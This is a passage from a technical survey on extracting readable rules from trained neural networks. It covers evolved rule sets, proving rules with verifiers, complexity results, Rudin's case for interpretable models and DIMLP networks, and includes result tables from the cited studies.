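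When rules conflict and the tail is still available, running the tail makes more sense than voting. The program has already computed the feature maps, and in VGG-19 the tail adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic. The rules then classify an input only when they all give the same class. The same approach works for inputs that no rule covers. In the example with ten inputs, the rules would classify eight and leave two to the network or to a person.

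Assigning a default class to inputs that no rule covers guarantees an answer, but the only explanation for it is that no rule applied. It can also hide that an input is unlike any of the samples. Defaults work best when the rules all describe one class. For example, the rules might describe the signs of a disease, with every other input counted as healthy. Such rules can't conflict, but explaining why someone is healthy means showing that none of the rules applies. Another option is to use the nearest rule, as Lam and colleagues did when they needed a heat map for an uncovered image.

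### NeuroRule: evolving a whole rule set

Methods that build rules one at a time must resolve conflicts between them afterwards. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) instead searches for a complete rule set, so each candidate set's score already reflects overlaps and gaps among its rules. This method is different from the NeuroRule that Rudy Setiono developed in the 1990s, which *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) lists among earlier algorithms.

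The new NeuroRule is pedagogical. The conditions in its rules compare a feature with a threshold or with another feature, and can multiply a feature by a number or raise it to a power. Every rule has a class and a weight. The program adds up the weights for each class from the rules that apply to an input, then picks the class with the highest total, or a default class if no rule applies.

The search imitates evolution. It maintains 100 rule sets for 200 generations, combining rules from successful sets and randomly changing thresholds, conditions and whole rules. It discards changes that produce contradictory or redundant conditions. The fitness of a rule set θ on N samples is

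f(θ) = (number of samples on which θ and the network give the same class) / N

Kodavanti and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean fidelity on the samples used for the search. A second version of the method also tries to minimise the total number of conditions, and keeps a range of rule sets that balance the two goals differently.

The researchers tested NeuroRule on three medical datasets, on breast tumours, heart disease and diabetes. For each one, they trained networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units on the middle 80, 90 or 95 percent of the data and set aside the patients with extreme values. They tested the networks and the rules on new patients from the middle and on the outlying patients. As a baseline, they used EVOTER, which runs the same search but tries to match the true classes instead of the network's outputs.

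The next table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs, on patients from the middle of the data. "Short" means the search also minimised the number of conditions. The last column is for rules evolved without the original data.

| Task and share of data in the middle | Network | EVOTER | NeuroRule | EVOTER, short | NeuroRule, short | NeuroRule, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
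| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 88.3 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 82.4 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 83.3 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 84.9 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 69.1 |
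| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 71.1 |

These are the accuracies on outlying patients:

| Task and share of data in the middle | Network | EVOTER | NeuroRule | EVOTER, short | NeuroRule, short | NeuroRule, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 75.9 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 86.7 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 88.7 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 90.8 |
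| Breast cancer, 95% | 98.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 88.7 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 77.7 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 74.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 71.9 | 83.2 | 85.7 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 69.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 69.7 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 69.6 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 71.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 70.1 |

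And these are the average numbers of conditions in a rule set:

| Task and share of data in the middle | EVOTER | NeuroRule | EVOTER, short | NeuroRule, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 47.5 | 38.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 52.8 | 73.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 150.4 | 64.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 61.3 | 132.4 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 72.7 | 75.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
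| Heart disease, 95% | 128.5 | 117.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 150.6 | 102.9 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 181.2 | 101.2 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 177.0 | 196.8 | 8.0 | 10.1 |

The most useful result is that the short rule sets are almost as accurate as the long ones. Cutting NeuroRule's rule sets from 39–197 conditions to 1.5–14 never lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points, so almost all of the conditions in the long sets were unnecessary.

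Kodavanti and colleagues also conclude that a network is a better teacher than the original data because it smooths out errors in the labels. The results for long rule sets support this: NeuroRule was more accurate than EVOTER in 15 of 18 comparisons. With short rule sets, it was more accurate in only 8 of 18. Short rules have little room to fit errors in the labels, which may be why the network no longer helped. (EVOTER's accuracies for diabetes in the middle of the data are identical in both versions, which may be a copying error, but leaving them out would not change the overall result.) Even with the second objective, NeuroRule's rule sets were larger than EVOTER's in three of nine cases, which contradicts the researchers' claim that they are consistently smaller.

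For the last column, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed access to the network but not to its training data. They drew each feature at random between its lowest and highest original values, ran the network on these inputs and evolved rules to match its outputs. In the middle of the data, these rules scored 0.7 to 7.5 points lower than rules evolved from real inputs.

They suggest that the network's boundaries are inaccurate where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced those boundaries. Random inputs make this likely because, like TREPAN's artificial inputs, they can combine values that never occur together, such as the radius of one cell nucleus with the area of another. The rules have few conditions, and these may then be used to classify such cases. The method also still depends on the original data for the range of every feature.

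### Rebuilding the rules as a network

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), turn extracted rules back into a network. They begin with a pedagogical method, fitting a CART decision tree to a trained network's outputs and converting the tree into rules. This gave 14 rules for the breast cancer data and 31 for the diabetes data.

A program called NeuralLog then builds a new network with a layer for each rule. A condition such as "mean_radius > 16" becomes a unit that outputs 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The layer multiplies the outputs of its conditions, so the rule gets a 1 only if all of them hold. Two rules A and B for the same class combine as

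A + B − A·B

which is 1 if either rule applies.

Alsowail and colleagues describe the new network as differentiable, meaning that training could adjust it in small steps. But a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a slope of zero everywhere else, so ordinary training can't move the threshold. Because its units output only 0 or 1, the new network computes the same thing as the rules.

Alsowail and colleagues tested which rules matter in three ways. For breast cancer, they removed every possible set of one, two or three rules from the 14, which took 469 experiments. They also computed Shapley values, which measure how much a rule changes the output on average when it is added to each possible combination of the other rules. Finally, they ranked the rules by the importance of their features in the tree.

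| Rule set | Breast cancer: rules | Accuracy | Diabetes: rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | | 94% | | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 14 | 89% | 31 | 72% |
| After removing three harmful rules | 11 | 92% | 28 | 73% |
| Chosen by feature importance | 5 | 90% | 11 | 66% |
| Chosen by Shapley values | 4 | 92% | 8 | 73% |

Removing one rule from the breast cancer classifier reduced its accuracy to 36 percent. That is close to the share of malignant tumours in the data, so the rule must have identified almost all of the benign ones.

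The rules were probably an ordered list, in which later rules leave out conditions that the earlier ones imply. Complete paths through a decision tree would all begin with the same test, but the listed rules have no feature in common. One tests only the texture of the nuclei and another only their fractal dimension. NeuralLog ignores the order of the rules, which would make them overlap. This would explain why removing some rules helped, even though rules from a decision tree should not conflict.

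The improvement from 89 to 92 percent is also small. The published accuracies fit a test set of 171 patients, so the improvement amounts to about five more patients classified correctly. Alsowail and colleagues seem to have used the same patients to choose the rules and to test them, which would inflate the final score.

The paper defines fidelity and lists it among its measures but reports no figure for it. Its method chose the rules by accuracy, so the four remaining rules may describe the original network better or worse than the 14 did. The paper's "structural guarantee" that predictions follow the rules applies only to the rebuilt network.

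### When rules beat the network they came from

In 2004, Zhou cited six studies in which extracted rules were more accurate on new examples than the network. Exact rules, such as Lal and Mithal's full lists, cannot be more accurate because they give the same answers as the network. Other rules can be more accurate only if they disagree with the network on some inputs, and the share of inputs on which they disagree must be at least as large as the gain in accuracy.

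Kodavanti and colleagues do not report NeuroRule's fidelity on new patients, but the accuracies of the rules and the network set limits on it. In the first breast cancer experiment, the short rules were 92.5 percent accurate on outlying patients and the network was 75.9 percent accurate. They must have disagreed on at least 16.6 percent of these patients, so fidelity was at most 83.4 percent. It could have been as low as 68.4 percent if the two never made the same mistake. The network made no errors on patients in the middle of the data, so the rules' fidelity there equals their accuracy, 94.7 percent.

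The rules therefore describe this network well on typical patients but much less well on unusual ones. They are right about most unusual patients, while the network is wrong about a quarter of them, so a hospital that used the rules to check the network would get a false sense of security, which is the danger Bewley warned of.

The same rules look good as a replacement for the network. NeuroRule's short rules beat it on outlying patients in seven of nine cases, but so did EVOTER's, which were evolved without any network. Extraction was therefore less useful than the comparison with the network suggests. The advantage seems to come from using a few simple conditions, which are less likely to go badly wrong on extreme values, so learning rules directly from the data is also worth trying for anyone who wants a readable classifier.

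A gain in accuracy can also come from how accuracy is measured. On unseen retinal scans, Lam and colleagues' rules were 98.1 percent accurate and the network 97.5 percent. Lam and colleagues attribute such results to the rules' score leaving out images that no rule covers, which may be harder to classify. But the rules left out only about one scan in a thousand here, which could account for at most 0.12 of the 0.64-point gain, so they must have corrected some of the network's mistakes.

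Research on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", also shows that higher fidelity does not always mean higher accuracy. According to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), students can differ greatly from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them. When both have the same design, imperfect matching often makes the student more accurate. But closer matching improved accuracy when the teacher was a group of large networks that far outperformed the student. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students matched their teachers and how well they performed.

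The gap can be even larger when each decision affects the next input. Bewley describes decision trees that imitated programs for driving a car. The largest trees matched more than 99.9 percent of the programs' decisions on unseen data, but medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Disagreements between the rules and the network can still help someone understand the network, as long as that person can see where they occur. In the retinal test, the two disagreed on about 16 of the 1,000 scans, and on at least five of those the rules were right and the network was wrong. An expert who checked only the scans where they disagreed would have found at least a fifth of the network's 25 errors.

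## Proving that a rule holds for every input, 2019 to 2026

Tests like the one on retinal scans can miss exceptions, whereas a proof also covers inputs that nobody has collected. It shows that every input that meets the rule's conditions gets the rule's class, which makes the rule true in Wurm's strict sense. Thrun used validity intervals to prove rules about a small robot-arm network in 1995. Current solvers can handle much larger networks and can produce an exception when a rule is false.

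### Turning a rule into constraints

To prove a rule, a program uses a solver to search for an exception, which is an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different class. The program writes the search as a list of constraints: the rule's conditions, the network's arithmetic, and the negated conclusion, which is that another class has a logit at least as high as the rule's class. If the solver shows that no input satisfies all the constraints, the rule holds for every input.

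The weighted sums in the network are linear constraints, but each ReLU unit adds a choice between two cases: either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0, where z is the unit's weighted sum and y is its output.

Take the earlier network with a single number t as its feature map, where A's logit minus B's is 2 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1). The rule "if t is below 2, then A" agreed with the network on all five reference images. The negated conclusion is that the difference is at most 0, and the solver checks it for each combination of unit states:

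| ReLU(t) | ReLU(t − 1) | Values of t | Negated conclusion | Exceptions if t < 2 | Exceptions if t < 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | at most 0 | 2 ≤ 0 | none | none |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | t ≥ 2 | none | none |
| on | on | above 1 | t ≥ 1.5 | 1.5 ≤ t < 2 | none |
| off | on | none | | none | none |

For the original rule, the solver returns an exception such as t = 1.75. For the corrected rule, "if t is below 1.5, then A", every row is a contradiction, so four small checks prove the rule for infinitely many inputs.

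A network with n hidden units has 2^n combinations of on and off states, but solvers can skip most of them. They first calculate the range of each unit's weighted sum under the rule's conditions. If the rule requires t to be below 1, for example, the second unit is always off, so the solver can skip every combination where it is on. The solver then picks a unit that could still be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, recalculates the ranges in each, and repeats. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tools combine this splitting with fast range calculations on graphics processors.

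### Prophecy: candidates from on-off patterns

A solver can only check rules that it is given. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) presents Prophecy, a tool that finds candidate rules in the on-off patterns of hidden units.

1. It runs the network on many inputs and records the class of each one and the state of every unit in a chosen layer.
2. It fits a decision tree that predicts the class from these states.
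3. It keeps the paths on which all the inputs have the same class, and ranks them by how many inputs they contain.
4. It sends a candidate to a verifier along with the negated conclusion.
5. If the verifier finds an exception, Prophecy tightens the rule by fixing every other unit in the layer that has the same state for all the inputs on the path. If that fails, it fixes the whole layer to the pattern of one input. If that fails too, it drops the rule.

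Their example network has two features, and its first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) turn on only the first unit and get class 1. The input (0, 1) turns on only the second and gets class 2. Both units are on for (1, 0), which gets class 1, and for (4, 3), which gets class 2. The tree therefore gives the candidate rule "if the first unit is on and the second is off, then class 1", or in terms of the features, "if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then class 1".

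The candidate rule is true. When the second unit is off, the later layers give class 1 a score of 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and class 2 the negative of that score. But the rule does not cover (1, 0), which is also in class 1.

A pattern in a later layer usually covers more inputs because it does not fix the states of units in earlier layers. Those inputs form a union of many convex polytopes, so they are harder to describe in terms of the features.

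Gopinath and colleagues tried Prophecy on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network they chose has six hidden layers of 50 units, and its output is either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. With 384,221 inputs, fitting trees to all six layers took four and a half minutes. One "clear of conflict" rule on the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs. The verifier proved it within five minutes, but only after two rounds of tightening. The proved version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units.

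They also proved 3,600 narrower rules, each taking about a minute, that correspond to single polytopes in the input space. To make these readable, they used linear programming to find a large box inside each polytope. The boxes can be extremely thin. One of them guarantees "clear of conflict" only if the other aircraft's speed is exactly 300 and its heading angle is exactly −2.83.

Proved rules can also shorten other proofs. To show that every input in some region gets "clear of conflict", one can prove that all of them follow a certain pattern in layer 5 and that the pattern always leads to that answer. For one region, these two proofs took two and five minutes, while a direct proof took 31 minutes. For a larger region, the direct proof had not finished after 12 hours, while no part of the divided proof took longer than 2 hours and 10 minutes. Those parts ran in parallel, so the second comparison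 overstates the method's advantage.

### What a Prophecy proof covers

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, which also allows rules that compare a unit's value with a threshold. For a class such as the digit 5, the tool sends the verifier nine separate queries, one for each other digit that might have a higher logit.

In their example, a network reads handwritten digits. The verifier took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covers 4,332 training images. But the rule's conditions apply to a layer with ten units, which appears to be the output layer. They require the unit for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other unit except the one for 9 to stay below 1,800. If these units are the logits, the rule shows little more than that the network chooses 5 when the score for 5 is high and most other scores are low.

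A rule for the digit 2 was more informative because it used on-off states in the layer before, but it was much harder to prove. After 20 minutes, the verifier had ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but run out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

The proofs also do not cover every input that matches the pattern. Prophecy restricts each feature, and each unit in the layer, to the range of values among the training inputs that support the rule, so an image with even one pixel outside its range is not covered. If the proof fails, the tool fixes the layer to the exact values from a single input and tries again. This always succeeds, because those values determine the output, but it proves only what running the network once would show. Users should therefore check which version of a rule the tool proved.

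### Space Explanations: a rule from the proof itself

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) prove a statement about one input and then use Craig interpolation to extract a rule from the proof, rather than guessing a rule and then checking it.

The statements "Ann is 34 and lives in Oslo" and "Ann is under 18 and plays chess" contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and mentions only what they have in common, which here is Ann's age. "Ann is at least 18" and "Ann is at least 30" are both interpolants. They keep the reason for the contradiction and drop irrelevant details, such as where Ann lives.

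For a network, the first statement gives the exact features of one input, such as a patient whom the network puts in the high-risk class. The second combines a description of the network's arithmetic with the claim that the output is not "high risk". The two statements share only the input features, so an interpolant is a condition on those features. This patient meets the condition, and the network must put every input that meets it in the high-risk class, so the condition is a proved rule.

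The slanted strip from the section on exact rules shows where the relations between features come from. That network's output is positive when 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is above zero. The output for the input (3, 2.5) is positive. It could be negative only if x₁ − x₂ or x₂ − x₁ were at least 1, but they are 0.5 and −0.5.

An interpolation algorithm can turn this proof into a rule in several ways. If it keeps only what the input implies about x₁ − x₂, the rule is x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, which covers a line. If it keeps everything that contradicts a negative output, the rule is that x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 1, which covers the whole strip. The rule also depends on the proof. A solver might eliminate the second possibility by showing that x₂ − x₁ is not positive, and the rule would then include x₂ ≤ x₁ and cover only half the strip.

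Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on three networks. They also shortened the rules by removing conditions that the proof did not need. Partial reduction removes some of these, while full reduction continues until no condition can go. The table gives averages for one of their five interpolation algorithms:

| | Heart attack risk | Obesity level | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 15 | 784 |
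| Hidden units | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Classes | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Conditions, no reduction | 51.0 (0.04 s) | 45.8 (0.30 s) | 209.0 (10.12 s) |
| Conditions, partial reduction | 44.6 (0.83 s) | 41.7 (7.94 s) | timed out |
| Conditions, full reduction | 3.8 (16.77 s) | timed out | timed out |

The time limit was two hours for all the inputs together, 303 patients for the heart network and 50 inputs for each of the others.

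Before reduction, the number of conditions is almost exactly the number of hidden units plus the number of other classes, which is 51, 46 and 209 for the three networks. An exact rule for one linear piece has that many conditions, so the unreduced rules probably describe the piece around the starting input, or part of it, much as OpenBox would. Reduction makes the rules useful. On the heart network it removed more than nine tenths of the conditions, and each removal can only enlarge the region a rule covers. Full reduction timed out on the other two networks, which left their rules with more than 40 conditions each.

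The choice of algorithm also matters. The most cautious one returned only the original input, while the most generous produced 67,331 conditions per digit.

### Comparison with interval rules

Earlier methods with proofs can only restrict features to separate intervals. They find a small set of features whose values guarantee the class, then widen each value into an interval as long as a solver confirms that the class can't change. The result is an axis-aligned box that depends on the order in which the features are widened. In the strip network, widening x₁ first from (3, 2.5) gives the interval from 1.5 to 3.5 and leaves no room to widen x₂, so the box is a line segment.

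Labbaf and colleagues built an interval method for the heart network and compared it with unreduced space explanations:

| Method | Conditions | Features no longer fixed to one value | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | 9.3 | 79% | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Space explanation | 51.0 | 100% | 1 | 0.04 s |
| Space explanation grown from an interval rule | 63.5 | 100% | 1 | 2.53 s |

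In general, neither kind of region contained the other. Starting from an interval rule always gave a larger region than the rule itself, but one with more conditions.

Labbaf and colleagues call their explanations more meaningful than interval rules, but they did not test them on people. An interval rule with nine conditions involves at most nine features, whereas a fully reduced space explanation has about four conditions, each of which can be a weighted sum of all 13 features. The space explanation also takes about 30 times as long to compute, but it is the better choice when the reader mainly wants to know how the features relate to each other.

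To show such relations, Labbaf and colleagues fix all but two features and plot the proved region for the remaining pair. In one plot, the risk of a heart attack is high for older patients with lower blood pressure. They say that these relations resemble real-world phenomena, but doctors usually treat high blood pressure as the danger. The network may have learned a quirk of its 303-patient dataset. A proof can't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a rule is faithful to the network.

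The method scales well with image size but badly with network depth. Labbaf and colleagues compared it with VeriX, which finds the pixels that guarantee a class by checking each pixel with a separate solver query. As images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while their method's stayed fairly stable. As the network grew from one to four hidden layers, their method's running time rose faster than VeriX's, probably because their general-purpose solver lacks optimizations for neural networks.

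### How hard checking can get

Wurm proved that checking whether a rule holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This means that every false rule has a short proof that it is false, and that checking rules is as hard as any other problem with this property. The short proof lists which ReLUs are on for an input that breaks the rule, and which side of each of the rule's hyperplanes that input lies on. Given this list, all the constraints are linear, and a program can quickly confirm that they have a solution. A method that always checked rules quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

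To show that checking is this hard, Wurm turns a famous problem, 3SAT, into a network and a rule. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three options each, such as "p or q or not r" and "not p or q or r". The construction uses the function

clip(s) = ReLU(ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1))

which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1.

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1.
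2. The network computes clip(2x − 1) for "true" and clip(1 − 2x) for "false". At least one of them is always 0, so a variable can't count as both.
3. For each clause, it adds up the values of the three options and clips the sum.
4. It adds up the results for all q clauses, subtracts q − 1 and applies ReLU. The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1". In the example, setting p and r to 1 and q to 0 gives both clauses the value 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the rule is false. If no choice of values satisfies all the clauses, the rule is true, so any method that can check the rule can also solve 3SAT.

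The rule in this argument is axis-aligned, so the worst case remains even when rules are kept in the most readable form. Wurm proves the same result for oblique and M-of-N rules. Thrun had already tried to verify extracted rules, as had Gopinath and colleagues, although Wurm writes that he knows of no earlier attempt.

Finding the smallest exact set of rules is at least as hard. In the 3SAT network, the smallest set of rules for an output of 1 is empty exactly when the clauses can't be satisfied, so finding it would also solve 3SAT. The problem is hard even without a network. Lam and colleagues choose hyperplanes using only a table of samples, and that task contains the NP-hard set cover problem. Programs therefore look for a rule from which no single condition can be removed, as in Labbaf and colleagues' full reduction, though removing conditions in another order might leave fewer.

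### Conflicts and gaps in a set of rules

Wurm also considers two properties of whole rule sets. A rule set is consistent if some network could satisfy all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. Both properties are co-NP-hard to check when conditions can mix "and" and "or" freely.

Most extracted rules are simpler, with conditions joined only by "and" and a single class as the conclusion. Conflicts between such rules can be found quickly by solving one linear program for each pair of rules that name different classes. Gaps are still hard to find, even when the rules are boxes, because 3SAT can be restated as asking whether a set of boxes leaves part of the space uncovered. Each clause becomes a box containing the variable assignments it rules out.

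Wurm also shows that a finite set of axis-aligned, oblique or M-of-N rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network it describes gives the same output everywhere. If the output varied, there would be a small region where it varies and where each rule applies either throughout or not at all. One could shift the outputs around slightly inside that region without breaking any rule, so the rules wouldn't determine the network.

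This applies to the exact numbers a network outputs. Rules can still determine the class of every input, as the decision tree for the three-class network does. OpenBox's rules also determine the numbers because, unlike Wurm's, they can contain formulas that relate the output to the input, such as "the score is 1 − x₁ + x₂".

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The problem is hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every network, but the networks in use may be easier. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. When researchers first studied these questions, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

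The competition's main track had 3,373 questions in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, either with a proof or with a counterexample. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to the 138 million of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. The success rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Weights per network | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
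| Safety of controllers over their whole range of states | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Small images, fully connected networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image networks trained to be provably robust, many hard cases | not given | 60 | 63% |

Organisers and entrants removed many easy questions, so these percentages do not show how often a verifier would succeed on a typical one. For the last row, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions for up to 1,000 seconds each. Only 5 percent timed out, but Kaulen drew 18 of the 60 competition questions from that group.

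The number of weights in a network is also a poor guide to whether someone could prove a rule extracted from it. Most of the image questions are about whether tiny changes to one picture can change its class. In the tests on vision transformers, for instance, each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. A useful rule covers many pictures, so far more units can switch on or off inside its region. The questions that cover large regions mostly involve networks with few features, such as the controllers, which have two to six.

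Lam and colleagues' rules for VGG-19 would be even harder to prove. Each rule covers an unbounded region, which includes feature maps unlike any that a photograph produces. Nothing in training makes the network give all of these the same class, so a solver would probably find some that break the rule. A proof would need extra conditions to exclude unrealistic feature maps, such as Prophecy's limits on each value, and would hold only under those conditions.

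A proof also depends on the software that produces it. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so an input extremely close to a boundary may get a different class in practice from the one proved. Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition tests for these with 100 networks built from 3SAT formulas whose answers are known. On the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They found none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to write out proofs that a separate program could check step by step.

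## Networks trained so that their rules can be read off

Rules about an ordinary network are hard to prove, partly because nothing in its training makes it easy to describe. Some researchers therefore restrict the network before training, so that whatever it learns translates into rules. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) gives the best-known argument for using readable models.

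### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If a separate explanation gave the same answer as the model on every input, people could use it instead of the model, so an explanation they need alongside the model must differ from it on some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a judge or doctor who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation or the model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly.

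The first step of Rudin's argument is too strong. The exact rules for a ReLU network agree with it everywhere, but they rarely replace it because they are as hard to read as its weights. The argument does hold for an explanation that is both exact and readable, which makes the network unnecessary. For example, the merged rule for the slanted strip can replace that network.

Rudin also objects that matching a model's outputs does not reveal how it works. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the features, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Likewise, rules learned only from a network's inputs and outputs can have high fidelity while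 using a feature that the network ignores.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the features are meaningful, as in most tables of data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. One example is a list of rules that predicts arrests within two years about as well as COMPAS, on data from Broward County, Florida:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest;
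- else if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- else if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- else predict no arrest.

Experts designed COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs and is not a neural network. Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The example is therefore better evidence against secret models than against neural networks.

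Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Two replies

One objection to training a readable network is that the network to be explained may already be in use. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that existing or inaccessible systems can only be explained afterwards. An inspector who has to assess a hospital's network learns nothing about it by training a different model. Rudin and co-authors warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that explanations can lend authority to black boxes and discourage people from looking for a replacement. The inspector still needs extracted rules, but this warning is a good reason to treat them as a way to find faults.

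The other reply is that the network may be more accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, a readable model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900, and a predictor built from explanations of the black box scored 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations works well, but concedes that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could also score well. That predictor was no more accurate than the readable model, so the only support for the black box in these results is that its own AUC was 0.017 higher than the readable model's.

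*Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how often readability reduces accuracy. The networks below provide some evidence, because most are restricted versions of designs that others train without restrictions.

### DIMLP: every boundary parallel to an axis

Guido Bologna's DIMLP ("discretized interpretable multi-layer perceptron") dates from 1998. Each unit in its first hidden layer receives only one input feature and applies a step function to it. Suppose such a unit outputs h = 1 if x > 3 and h = 0 otherwise, and the network answers "triangle" when 10h − 6 is positive. The total is 4 when x > 3 and −6 otherwise, so the network's decision boundary is at x = 3. If the weight on h were 5 instead of 10, the total would never be positive, and the threshold would not affect the answer.

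In practice, the step function is a staircase with 50 steps that approximates the sigmoid, so each feature has 50 possible thresholds. The network can have any number and kind of later layers, but they receive only the level each feature has reached. Every boundary is therefore axis-aligned, and the first layer's weights determine its possible positions.

A DIMLP is thus exactly equivalent to a set of axis-aligned rules, but the complete set can be enormous. Nine features at 51 levels each give about 2.3 quadrillion boxes. *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2017) instead uses the training data to find the thresholds where the class changes. The method builds a tree from these thresholds, turns its paths into rules, and removes or loosens conditions as long as the rules still match the network on all the training data. The next table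 shows the results on new data, in percent. All rows but the last are for groups of networks that decide together.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Breast cancer | 97.1 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| Handwritten 5s and 8s | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 262 | 7.4 |
| Handwritten 5s and 8s, one deep network | 99.5 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 879 | 7.7 |

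The deep network was the most accurate on digits, but its rules were less accurate than those from the group. Images that no rule covers count as matches in the fidelity figures, because the network itself classifies them. Counting them as failures lowers the fidelity of the deep network's rules to 93.0 percent.

### From DIMLP to forests and image networks

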